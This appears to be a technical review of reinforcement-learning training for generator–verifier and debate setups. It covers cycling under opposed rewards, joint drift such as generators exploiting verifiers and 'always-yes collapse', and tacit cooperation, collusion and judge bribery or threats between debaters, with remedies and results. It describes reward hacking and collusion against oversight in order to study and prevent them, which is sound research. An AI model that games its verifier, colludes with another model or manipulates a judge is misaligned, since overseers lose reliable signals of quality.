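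(new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by 1 percent a step. One trip round takes about 63 steps and ends about 37 percent further out than it began. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that the growth factor is 1 + η² for any step size η, so smaller steps slow the spiral but don't turn it inward. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains that with infinitely small steps, play circles forever at its starting distance. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains that play spirals outward because a finite step along the tangent to this circle always lands outside it.

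Opposed rewards don't have to cycle, though. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a zero-sum game in which one player lowers f = x² + y² and the other raises it. Neither player's slope depends on the other's position, so they don't cycle, and the game has a potential. It doesn't settle either, because the second player's parameter grows without limit. Other zero-sum games do converge. If we add 0.05x² − 0.05y² to xy, each player is penalized slightly for moving away from zero, and with the same step size the squared distance from the origin shrinks by about 1 percent a step.

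Many practical schemes, including prover-verifier games, mix shared and opposed interests. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) studies idealised learning in three-player games with this mix. When the players' interests are purely opposed, play keeps returning close to where it started, but this pattern breaks down as the shared part grows. The paper leaves open how well learning algorithms perform in these mixed games.

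### Remedies from GAN research

Researchers worked out most of the remedies for cycling in neural networks on GANs. Gidel and colleagues tested several on the same game, f = xy. With a step size of 0.1, their formulas give these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | Squared distance grows by 1 percent a step |
| Players take turns | Play stays within bounds but never reaches the equilibrium |
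| Players take turns, and the developer averages all their past positions | The average approaches the equilibrium |
| Each player computes its slope one step ahead, then moves | Squared distance shrinks by about 1 percent a step |

Averaging the players' positions doesn't make simultaneous steps converge, because the spiral grows faster than the average can cancel it. Looking ahead does work, but it needs two slope calculations per update. Optimistic updates need only one, because they reuse the previous slope to predict the next. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proved in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) that with these updates the players' final positions, and not only their averages, converge in games like xy. The benefits were smaller on real image data, where Gidel and colleagues improved standard quality scores by 4 to 6 percent.

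A related remedy, used in *Fictitious GAN* (2018), is to train each network against past versions of the other. This keeps an abandoned strategy from working again as soon as the current opponent can no longer counter it. Cai and colleagues' store of past answers serves the same purpose for language models.

Two-speed training gives the generator and discriminator different learning rates. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves that this converges to a local equilibrium if the discriminator would converge when the generator is held fixed. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin built a tiny GAN that breaks this assumption. The real data consist only of the number 0, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. The line's slope pushes the generator's output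 towards 0, but the slope is steepest when the output reaches 0, so the output overshoots. Whenever the output isn't 0, a steeper line always scores better, so the discriminator has no best slope to converge to, and two-speed training didn't help the GAN converge.

Regularisation did help, in this case either penalising the discriminator's steepness or adding random noise to its inputs. Mescheder and colleagues proved that both make this small GAN converge when it starts near its equilibrium, but real training starts far from equilibrium. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* that penalising steepness only at real images met the theory's conditions but still let training diverge. Penalising it at generated images as well made training stable.

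None of these proofs covers language models trained by reinforcement learning on sampled text. Developers use similar measures anyway, such as GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from an older copy of the model. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate fourfold to stabilise debate training, though in the xy game a lower learning rate would only slow the spiral.

### Cooperative rewards that diverged

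One large experiment appears to contradict the potential-game argument, which suggests that sharing rewards should make training more stable. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, built 20 simulated environments where agents' interests partly align and partly conflict, and trained 16 algorithms under three reward schemes. Each agent received its own payoff under private rewards, the group average under cooperative rewards, and its own payoff plus a weighted share of the others' under an intermediate scheme.

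In one environment, six agents decide how much to contribute to a simulated software project modelled on the Apache web server. Three closely related algorithms often failed there when numbers inside their networks overflowed and produced undefined results.

| Reward scheme | Runs | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 39 | 4 |
| Intermediate | 39 | 39 |
| Cooperative | 39 | 39 |

Three other algorithms converged under all three schemes, so sharing the reward was not enough to cause the failure. Pant and Yu then ran 135 shorter tests of the three failing algorithms, varying the reward scheme and the learning rate of the network that estimates future reward. Every test diverged at the same step, including those with private rewards. The failure therefore seems to come from how these algorithms update that network in this environment. The longer runs made their first such update later,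 which Pant and Yu think gave most of the private-reward runs time to escape. They haven't isolated why none of the others did.

The experiment doesn't compare shared with opposed rewards, because private rewards in these environments aren't zero-sum. Private rewards also don't always do better. In a negotiation environment, another algorithm settled at negative returns in three of seven private-reward runs but earned positive returns under the intermediate scheme.

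The results don't refute the theory, which assumes small steps along the true slope, because these algorithms follow a slope estimated by another network. Large steps can make a shared reward unstable even when the slope is exact. Suppose one player controls x, the other controls y, and both receive the reward −(x − y)², which is highest when the two numbers match. With a step size of 0.6, if only one player moves, it overshoots slightly and the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size. If both move at once, each moves far enough to close the gap alone, so together they overshoot and the gap grows by 40 percent a step.

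### Cross-play: telling progress from cycling

Developers can use cross-play to tell whether the generator and verifier have stopped changing, are improving at the same pace, or are cycling. They save checkpoints (copies of the models) during training and pit checkpoints from different stages against each other. The win rate of the current generator against the current verifier can't distinguish these cases because it can stay flat in all three.

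In the xy game, we can freeze the generator at its starting point, (1, 0), where it gives long answers, and test later verifiers against it. With very small steps, the verifier from a quarter of the way round the circle has learned to distrust long answers and gains 1. The verifier from three quarters of the way round distrusts short answers and loses 1. After a full circle, the verifier is back at 0. If it were really improving, it would keep or extend its early gains.

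Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, applied this to GANs. They saved 20 checkpoints of a generator and discriminator trained on photographs of house numbers, and played every generator against every discriminator. Each match also included real images, as in GAN training, so a discriminator could not do well by calling everything fake. Later generators fooled more discriminators, which was consistent with a standard measure of image quality.

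*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes the ideal result, in which each checkpoint beats all earlier ones and loses to all later ones. In its experiments on repeated rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trained only against its current self learned to beat its most recent versions. An agent that trained against the later half of its history beat that half but tended to lose to versions just outside it. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints can therefore look like steady progress when there is none. They can show whether the players are still changing, but matches between distant checkpoints are needed to distinguish progress from a slow cycle. Kenton and colleagues compared nearby checkpoints in their debate run and saw no clear cycling.

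Results can fall between settling and cycling. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, later checkpoints usually, but not always, beat earlier ones. Agents trained against a wider range of past opponents went longer before they seemed to stop improving.

Cross-play between separate runs can also expose arbitrary codes under a shared reward. A generator that settled on the truthful code earns 1 with its own verifier and 0 with a verifier from a run that settled on the reversed code. This mismatch shows that at least one pair uses a private convention, but not which pair is truthful. If both runs had settled on the reversed code, there would be no mismatch. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their tournaments, which rate a model only relative to the other entrants.

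### Stability and truth

The reversed code is exactly as stable as the truthful one. A verifier that accepts everything can be just as stable when its own approval is the reward, because every answer already earns the maximum. Huang and colleagues' experiment also shows that stable training doesn't guarantee a good result. On images with 1,000 possible combinations of digits, two versions of the GAN trained stably with both penalties in place, but one produced all 1,000 combinations and the other only 693.

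Cycling doesn't prove that a pair has become less accurate, either. In the answer-length example, the generator could stay equally accurate throughout the cycle. But cycling makes the result depend on when training stops. A developer with labels can test the checkpoints and keep the best, as Anil and colleagues did when their verifier's performance fluctuated. Kenton and colleagues point out that without labels nobody can identify the best stopping point, so training itself has to keep performance at its peak. Stability is therefore most valuable when labels are missing, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether a stable pair has settled on the truth.

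## Joint drift: how generator and verifier move away from the truth together

In joint drift, a generator and verifier change so that their measured reward rises while true quality falls. This can happen in three ways, which the running example can illustrate. In that example, the honest checker accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so it approves 58 percent of all answers.

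- **Exploiting.** The generator learns to write the kind of wrong answer that the checker misses. If its next 100 answers include 50 right ones and 50 wrong ones of that kind, the unchanged checker accepts 45 right answers and all 50 wrong ones. Approval rises to 95 percent.
- **Rewriting.** The generator still produces 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, but an update makes the checker accept 95 percent of each kind. Approval again reaches 95 percent. The answers are no worse yet, but right and wrong ones now earn the same on average, so nothing stops them from getting worse.
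- **Going stale.** The generator's errors become subtler, and the unchanged checker now classifies only 60 percent of each kind correctly. Approval drops to 52 percent, so staleness doesn't raise the reward by itself, but it gives the generator more mistakes to exploit.

A developer can detect rewriting by rescoring a fixed set of old answers during training, because those scores change only if the verifier does. Detecting exploitation or staleness requires checking new answers against an external anchor, and the two are hard to tell apart because the same training causes both.

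The experiments below show how much drift comes from shared weights and poor labels. None of them rewards the verifier for raising objections, so they don't test whether a zero-sum reward would reduce drift.

### An experiment that separates the routes

Chen and Pan studied Scale-RAE, an image model with about 3.9 billion parameters that can both generate and interpret pictures. It generates by turning a text prompt into a latent, an internal code that a decoder can turn into a picture. The model's language component serves as the verifier. It takes the latent and the prompt as input, and the reward is the raw score it assigns to "Yes" as the answer to whether they match.

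Chen and Pan compared this matching verifier with a denoising verifier, which adds noise to the latent and measures how well the model can remove it. They tested each verifier with the model's original weights (frozen) and with its current weights (shared), which changed as the generator trained, and ran each of the four versions with five random seeds. All four versions trained the same parts of the generator, so any difference between the frozen and shared versions must come from the weights used for scoring.

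True quality was measured with two benchmarks of how well pictures follow prompts, GenEval and DPG-Bench, and a panel of three outside models that predict human preferences. The starting model scored 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval.

| Verifier | Weights | Change in GenEval | Variety of pictures (1 = starting model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Matching | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
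| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The matching verifier was frozen, so exploitation must explain its 7.6-point loss. The pictures remained coherent, and the original model could easily have produced them, but they followed the prompt less closely. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van. A filter for strange-looking pictures would probably have missed these errors.

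The denoising verifier served as a control. It made the pictures much more alike but barely changed GenEval, which suggests that loss of variety doesn't explain the matching verifier's failure. However, the denoising verifier's score rose by only 0.2, compared with 3.8 for the shared matching verifier, so the generator may have found little in it to exploit.

### Shared weights changed a verifier that had no reward

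Sharing weights added only 1.8 points to the GenEval loss, but that figure doesn't show whether the verifier had become worse. To test this directly, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one latent that satisfied the prompt and one that didn't. They measured the verifier's ranking AUC, which is the probability that it scores a good latent above a bad one (0.5 for random guessing).

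The frozen verifier stayed at 0.812, while the shared verifier fell to a median of 0.630, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. The shared verifier got worse in all five seeds. It did worst when the bad latent was a near miss (0.585), which is when a generator that already draws well most needs guidance.

These changes were a side effect of the generator's updates to the weights it shares with the verifier. The verifier was not rewarded for them, and no training signal passed through its scores. Neither a zero-sum nor a shared reward can therefore explain the damage, and changing the verifier's reward would not stop the generator's updates from causing it. At best, a reward for accurate verdicts might repair the damage as training continues.

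In a separate set of runs, Chen and Pan varied how closely the verifier followed the generator. A drop of less than 0.17 in outside scores could be noise.

| Weights used for scoring | Loss of ranking AUC | Change in outside scores |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's current weights | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| A slow-moving average of them | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Current weights for 250 steps, then locked | 0.056 | −0.54 |
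| Original weights throughout | 0 | −0.58 |

Freezing the verifier removed about half of the damage by this measure, but on GenEval, sharing weights accounted for only about a fifth of the damage (1.8 points of 9.4). By either measure, a developer who separates the weights still has a serious exploitation problem.

### Why refreshing the verifier on its own labels failed

The frozen verifier also became less reliable at ranking the generator's current pictures as training went on. Chen and Pan compared its rankings with the outside panel's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Exploitation may explain some of this drop. Once training has pushed every picture towards a high score, the remaining differences may mostly reflect the verifier's mistakes.

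Chen and Pan tried to correct the drift by updating the verifier on recent pictures and freezing it again, over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Agreement with the outside panel recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it decayed again within every round. Because the verifier labelled the new pictures itself, its mistakes became its training labels, and the updates added no new information about which pictures were good.

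### Repair with a few outside scores

Chen and Pan's repair locks the verifier after 250 steps and anchors a small share of the pictures by replacing the verifier's scores with the outside panel's. With a locked verifier, anchoring one picture in 16 reduced the fall in the panel's scores from 0.54 to 0.03. With a shared verifier, the scores still fell by 0.59 with the same number of anchors, and by 0.27 even when one picture in four was anchored. The benchmarks are better evidence because the panel both supplied the anchors and measured the result.

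| Training | Pictures scored from outside | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Locked verifier alone | None | 44.9 | 74.5 |
| Locked verifier with anchors | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 |
| The same, scoring at four noise levels | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 80.5 |
| Full method, which also chooses what to anchor | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 |
| Outside panel only | All | 51.5 | 77.8 |
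| Separate 7-billion-parameter verifier only | All | 56.0 | 79.0 |

The anchors account for 9.5 of the 15.3 GenEval points that the full method gains over the locked verifier alone. The verifier also scores each latent as it is and with three amounts of added noise, so a picture can't earn a high reward from one lucky score. Using these noise levels adds 4.1 points.

The full method also compares the drifting shared verifier's scores with the locked copy's. When the gap is large, it sends the pictures with the most inflated scores to the outside panel, then uses the corrections to adjust the scores of the remaining pictures.

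Using the panel as an anchor for every picture gave a lower GenEval score than using it for one in 16. The panel's scores rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 under the full method, so the generator was probably exploiting the panel too.

Penalizing the generator for moving away from its starting point was not an adequate substitute for anchors. When the penalty was weak enough to allow learning, the outside scores still fell, because the original model could easily have produced the pictures that could be used to exploit the verifier.

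Chen and Pan reproduced both the failure and the fix on a second image model, Show-o2. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with a locked verifier alone and rose to 79.2 with the full method. They ran the two-by-two comparison only on Scale-RAE, so the evidence for rewriting comes from a single model.

### A language model that approved its own answers

*Soft-SVeRL* reports a larger fall for a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The model graded its own responses against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it approved. By step 400, its score on IFEval, a benchmark that checks such instructions with fixed rules, had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 percent.

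The researchers use the term "always-yes collapse" for a verifier that comes to approve nearly everything. Rewarding self-approval makes this likely. The falling IFEval score fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the score would also fall if the generator exploited an unchanged verifier.

They suggest two mechanisms. One is that the generator and verifier start with the same misconceptions, so the verifier tends to approve the generator's most common errors, as a frozen copy also would. The other is the leak through shared weights, which lets an update raise the reward by making verdicts more lenient instead of making answers better.

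How strongly training pushes the verifier towards leniency depends on how the algorithm treats the verdicts. If it treats them as fixed numbers, leniency can arise only as a side effect, as in Chen and Pan's experiment. If it also rewards the verifier's own "yes" outputs, it encourages leniency directly. The researchers describe both roles as optimised jointly on the verifier's reward, which could mean either approach.

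The available comparisons stop at different points in training:

| Source of the reward | Training step | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model's own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| The model's own verdicts, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| A separate 20-billion-parameter verifier | 200 | 82.4 |
| The same | 500 | 84.2 |
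| A separate 120-billion-parameter verifier | 200 | 84.0 |
| The same | 500 | 85.0 |
| The fixed rules themselves | 500 | 88.9 |

Comparison with the frozen copy best separates the effect of shared weights from that of a weak verifier. The frozen copy started with the same abilities as the verifier that collapsed, but the generator trained against it neither improved nor got worse. Sharing weights therefore probably caused most of the collapse, though the frozen run was only half as long. The separate verifiers did better than the frozen copy partly because they were more capable, so separate weights don't explain their whole lead.

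The safeguards address both mechanisms. Besides training on labelled examples, the verifier votes several times on each item to reduce noise. It also trains on recent answers whose votes were lopsided enough to serve as provisional labels. The penalty for unearned approval applies to "yes" votes on responses that fail at least one item by the verifier's own vote count.

With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the IFEval score was 74.8 percent. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6, then adding recent answers raised it to 76.3, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0. Each change added less than one point, or about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts, so their order of importance is uncertain. All four versions used labelled examples, so the results don't show whether the penalty would work without them.

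The 77.0 comes from a new 100-step run that started at 73.9, so it isn't a recovery from 55.1. The run shows that self-verification can produce a small gain with labels and safeguards, but it was too short to show that the safeguards would prevent a collapse by step 400.

### When agreement replaces truth

A model can drift even without a separate verifier. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers the same question many times and receives a reward whenever an answer matches the most common one. *CoVerRL* describes how this leads to a "consensus trap", in which the model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate.

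Suppose that all 64 attempts at a question are wrong and 20 of them give the same answer, the most common one. Those 20 are wrongly rewarded, but the other 44 correctly get nothing, so 69 percent of the rewards are accurate. Training then makes the common answer more common. Once 60 attempts agree on it, only 4 of the 64 rewards (6 percent) are accurate, even though the most common answer hasn't changed.

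In a TTRL run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer stayed around 70 percent. This resembles rewriting the standard for a correct answer, because the generator's own output sets that standard and changes with every update. Discarding questions with weak agreement helped only briefly, since training soon produced strong agreement on wrong answers too.

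To catch those errors, CoVerRL's verifier role reads the reasoning behind each majority answer. It is rewarded for accepting majority answers and rejecting the least common ones, in equal numbers. Reward accuracy stayed above 90 percent without outside labels. The verifier went from catching 22 percent of wrong majority answers to catching nearly 50 percent, while discarding only about 5 percent of the correct ones.

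The same model's first answers averaged 36.9 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 33.1 for TTRL. After revision, the averages were 38.7 and 33.0. On MATH500, training the model to verify mattered more than using its verdicts to filter questions. First answers scored 69.0 percent with the full method, 67.1 without the filter, and 64.6 without verifier training, which is about the same as TTRL's 65.1. Sharing weights between the roles could have been an advantage here, because practice at checking may have improved the answers directly.

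This kind of training also caused a collapse in the opposite direction. When the researchers combined majority-vote labels with an existing method for self-correction, the verifier began rejecting almost everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45 percent to nearly zero. They attribute this to unbalanced examples, in which the accepted solutions resembled one another but the rejected ones varied widely, so the verifier mostly learned what to reject. CoVerRL avoided this collapse, but it changed both the balance of examples and the training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

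*CoVerRL* shows that a generator and verifier with shared weights can improve without an external anchor, at least when most of the generator's majority answers start out correct. On harder questions, where most majority answers are wrong, the verifier would learn mostly from wrong labels and so have little chance of correcting those answers.

### Updating a verifier with separate weights

Separate weights prevent rewriting, but the verifier still has to keep up with the generator. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed verifier with one updated during training. Its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier takes the question, the generator's solution and a reference answer, and outputs a score.

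With the fixed verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator improved until about step 120. Its training reward then jumped to nearly 1, and its accuracy on MATH500 began to collapse. With the updated verifier, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

| Reward for the generator | MATH500 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 20.2 |
| Fixed verifier | 29.7 | 1.4 |
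| Updated verifier | 58.1 | 23.2 |
| Rule-based answer check | 57.6 | 23.3 |

(The paper reports the fixed verifier's average over five benchmarks as 38.9, but the five scores average 29.2.) A second generator from another model family showed the same collapse and benefit from updating the verifier.

Each update used one solution that a rule-based check had confirmed against the reference answer, and a corrupted version of it with a wrong final answer. The rule-based check suits this job because the solutions it accepts are usually correct. On one test set, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, although it missed 204 other correct ones. The updates combined fresh examples with reliable labels, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Rewarding the generator directly with the rule-based check gave nearly the same results, so the labels could have trained it almost as well by themselves.

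The updated verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout, so the updates evidently didn't improve its judgment in general. They seem to have corrected its mistakes on the generator's current outputs, which a fixed test set wouldn't measure.

### Fresh examples or true labels?

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) separated the effect of the labels from the effect of updating. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write short Python programs. The verifier was a simple statistical model that used surface features of the code and its syntax to predict how well a program would do on its tests. It shared no weights with the generator.

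The researchers compared four rewards for the generator over 400 steps. The first came from a verifier that learned from 1,600 programs they had run and then stayed fixed. The second and third came from verifiers that began the same way but were trained again every 25 steps on a tenth of the generator's recent programs, one using labels from running those programs and the other using a language model's estimates. The fourth came directly from running every program. The table gives averages over the last 25 steps.

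| Reward for the generator | Reward received | Score from running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Verifier updated on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Verifier updated on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The fixed verifier gave the highest reward but led to by far the worst programs, which had shrunk to about 17 tokens each. Updating it on a language model's labels recovered 0.225 points, although those labels missed the true score by 0.32 on average. Using test results as labels added another 0.109. By this measure, fresh examples mattered more than perfect labels, but both helped.

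That result seems to conflict with the image experiment, in which updates on self-made labels helped less each time. But the language model that labelled the programs was not the verifier being updated. Its mistakes were at least partly different from the verifier's, so its labels gave the verifier new information.

These figures come from one run of each version, and the researchers chose a weak verifier so that exploitation would appear quickly. Even the generator rewarded with test results ended well below its best earlier score of 0.687, so some of the decline in the other runs may have causes other than drift.

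### Choosing what to label

If drift calls for outside labels, a developer with a small budget has to choose where to use them, and results so far on how to choose are mixed. In Chen and Pan's experiment, targeting anchors at pictures with inflated scores helped most when anchors were scarce. With one picture in 64 anchored, the GenEval score was 53.5 with targeting and 50.1 with a fixed schedule.

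Reddy M and Karmakar found a much larger advantage in an artificial programming task. Labelling the 300 programs that the verifier had picked as best improved it more than labelling 3,000 random ones. On real Python code the advantage disappeared. With 720 labels each, random programs gave slightly better results (0.170 against 0.147 on a measure of how well the verifier finds good programs). Reddy M and Karmakar ruled out two explanations for the disappearance but don't yet know the cause.

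The correction also has to change how the verifier ranks answers. Reddy M and Karmakar used test results to rescale a language model's scores for code without changing their order. This reduced the average error by about 30 percent but couldn't change which program scored highest. It also made the worst errors larger. The model's scores were too low on average, so the correction raised them, including those of bad programs that were already scored too high. For the most overrated programs, the average excess grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

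The researchers also hoped that the verifier's error on the labelled samples would serve as an alarm, growing whenever its scores moved further from the true results. Over 15 updates, the rank correlation between that error and the gap between scores and true results was only 0.06, well below the 0.5 they had required. The updates still protected the generator, but because the alarm didn't work, a low error on the labelled samples would not have been a safe reason to stop labelling.

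## Tacit cooperation: when sparing each other pays

In the drift experiments, the generator usually gained from the verifier's mistakes, while the verifier had no stake in them. In tacit cooperation, both earn more because the verifier leaves errors unexposed or the generator makes its outputs trivial to judge. Reinforcement learning can lead them to this without any agreement if each small step raises both rewards. In explicit collusion, by contrast, the models agree on a plan through messages.

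Harmless teamwork also raises both rewards, so a rise in both is a warning sign only if it doesn't come from more right answers. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a harmless form of debate in which each debater's reward is how much its message reduces uncertainty about the true answer. A debater that copies its opponent's argument adds no information and gets no reward. However, a developer without labels can't directly measure this reduction.

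### The case for opposed rewards

Suppose the generator receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. Any change in behaviour that gives the generator 0.1 more gives the critic 0.1 less. No joint change can benefit both, even if they communicate, so they have no incentive to spare each other.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a case without this property, in which both debaters earn a reward when both answers seem good. This gives them an incentive of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Suppose two debaters have each given a flawed answer. A debater who exposes the other's flaw gains one point and the other loses one, and the judge gives each a bonus b if neither answer looks flawed. The first number in each cell is the first debater's reward.

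| | Second debater exposes | Second debater spares |
|---|---|---|
| First debater exposes | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| First debater spares | −1, 1 | b, b |

With b = 0.2, both debaters do better by sparing each other than by exposing each other. In a single game, each would still expose the other, because that earns 1 instead of 0.2. If the game repeats and a betrayed debater never spares again, betrayal earns 1 once and nothing afterwards, while sparing earns 0.2 every round. Sparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 80 percent. With b = 0, sparing earns nothing, so repetition can't make it worthwhile.

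Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They thought this would make things worse, because the game would no longer be zero-sum, and debate relies on each debater pointing out flaws in the other's arguments.

Even when every round has a constant sum, both players can gain by cooperating across rounds if they give the rounds different relative weights. Suppose the first of two questions counts double for the generator and the second counts double for the critic. If r rises by 0.1 on the first question and falls by 0.1 on the second, the generator gains 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the critic gains −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. GRPO can create such weights because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, and the generator's groups differ from the critic's. The effect is probably small, since each update treats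 the opponent as fixed and so can't optimize for such a trade.

### Penalties, draws and other additions

Real training rarely uses only r and 1 − r as rewards. Kenton and colleagues subtract a penalty when a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit, in proportion to the excess. A player whose private reasoning has the wrong format gets −1 instead of its reward. Either penalty makes the two rewards add up to less than 1, so the players can gain together by avoiding penalties.

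Suppose each side can win 0.2 of the judge's votes from the other by exceeding the word limit, at a penalty of 0.1. If both exceed it, the votes split evenly and each ends up with 0.4, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed within it. Penalties only subtract from the total, so it can't exceed 1. The players reach that maximum when both stay within the limit, and then have nothing left to gain together. A critic might still leave out a true objection to save words, but that is an effect of the word limit, not cooperation.

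Bonuses are more dangerous. A draw that gives each side half keeps the sum constant, and a draw that gives more than half does not. Cai and colleagues' tie bonus is an example. Their critic ended up declaring mostly ties, which could be tacit cooperation or could mean that the critic often couldn't tell the answers apart. (Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, in preliminary runs that did no better than training without a critic.)

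A reward for good form can have the same effect as a bonus. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. In the simplest case, the program writer earns P, the share of new tests its program passes. The test writer earns

0.5 × V + 0.5 × (1 − P)

where V is the share of its tests that are valid, meaning that they run, don't repeat one another and predict the right output. Without V the two would be fully opposed. Their rewards wouldn't add up to a constant, but doubling the test writer's reward, which changes none of its preferences, would fix that. With V included, the doubled total is 1 + V, so the pair can gain together by making more of the tests valid.

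| Tests | P | V | Program writer earns | Test writer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, half of them valid | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Easy, all valid | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Hard, all valid | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

In these invented cases, moving from the first row to the second benefits both models but weakens the tests. The move is attractive only while the test writer can't reach the third row, so the weight on validity matters a lot. When Wang and colleagues made validity the test writer's whole reward, the tests became trivial and the program writer's reward was inflated. With no weight on validity, training became unstable, and the test writer found hard tests mostly by chance. Equal weights worked best. With them, a 1.5-billion-parameter program writer averaged 56.95 percent on three benchmarks, slightly above the 56.23 percent it reached with human-annotated tests. Wang and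 colleagues checked every generated test against a known correct solution, so the pair had an external standard throughout training.

### One model in both roles

When a single model plays both sides, both rewards update the same weights. If the training algorithm credited the whole exchange with the sum of the two rewards, it would not matter which role won. In a constant-sum game the model would learn nothing, and in a game with a bonus it would learn to collect the bonus.

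Wang and colleagues use two models to avoid what they call self-collusion. They argue that a single model that sees its own program while writing the tests will write trivial ones, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. Separate models may prevent this, but their experiments don't show it, because the single model they used for comparison never saw the program when writing tests. That model averaged 55.88 percent. When they hid the program from the separate test writer as well, the average was 55.00 percent, so the advantage of their method seems to come from letting the test writer see the program.

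The better reply to the objection is to credit each role's text only with that role's reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *SPIRAL*, where one model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, all zero-sum. They weight each player's turns by that player's result minus the running average for that role in that game.

The separate averages for each role correct for unequal positions. If the first player wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest, its average result is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. With one average for both, which would be zero, training would reinforce the first player's moves even when they were ordinary. Without separate averages, after about 200 training steps the models stopped reasoning before their moves. Kenton and colleagues also keep the roles apart, by sampling several critiques of the same fixed solution,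 so that a critique scores well only by beating the others.

An update for one role can still accidentally damage the other, as happened to Chen and Pan's image verifier. But a critic in a game with opposed rewards has its own reward, which should at least counteract some of the damage.

### Aims outside the game

Under zero-sum rewards, the generator and critic can't both gain reward by cooperating, but they may pursue something other than reward. Two copies of one model could share an aim, such as getting a certain kind of flawed code accepted, and give up reward to achieve it. The critic would lose reward by cooperating in this way, but opposed rewards don't rule it out.

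Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test in which they told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. When the generator obeyed, both were arguing for a deliberately weakened judge to accept an error. At first the critic missed blatant mistakes or conceded to flawed mathematics. Over training, the generator stopped following its instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debate with ordinary prompts. The critic kept inventing flaws, which made the judge's verdicts worse.

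This is encouraging but is only weak evidence about opposition itself, because a generator with no critic also recovered from the same kind of prompt. The judge's preference for right answers may explain most of the recovery. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to override than an aim learned in earlier training, and the researchers left such learned aims for future work.

Their ordinary debate runs give more direct evidence. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, just like a critic told to attack. The reward had removed its habit of sparing the generator, along with concessions the generator deserved.

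Training can correct a critic only if the critic sometimes tries the better behaviour. Suppose it exposes a certain kind of error in 1 percent of its critiques, and the algorithm compares critiques in groups of eight. About 8 percent of groups then contain a critique that exposes the error, which training can reinforce. If the critic exposes the error only once in 10,000 critiques, fewer than 0.1 percent of groups contain one. A generator and critic that firmly share an aim could therefore keep it for a long time, even though the reward does not support it.

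### When the players can influence the judge

A judge that votes for the more persuasive side only moves reward from one player to the other. Their rewards still sum to 1, so the judge's bias doesn't by itself let both players gain by cooperating.

The players' total reward can change if they influence how the judge assigns rewards. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions debaters that exploit a bug in the system, or that bribe or threaten the judge, and notes that the judge only has to believe the promise or threat for it to work. If the judge penalises both sides for an inconclusive debate, they also share an interest in making the debate look conclusive. A judge that learns during the same run becomes a third player with its own reward.

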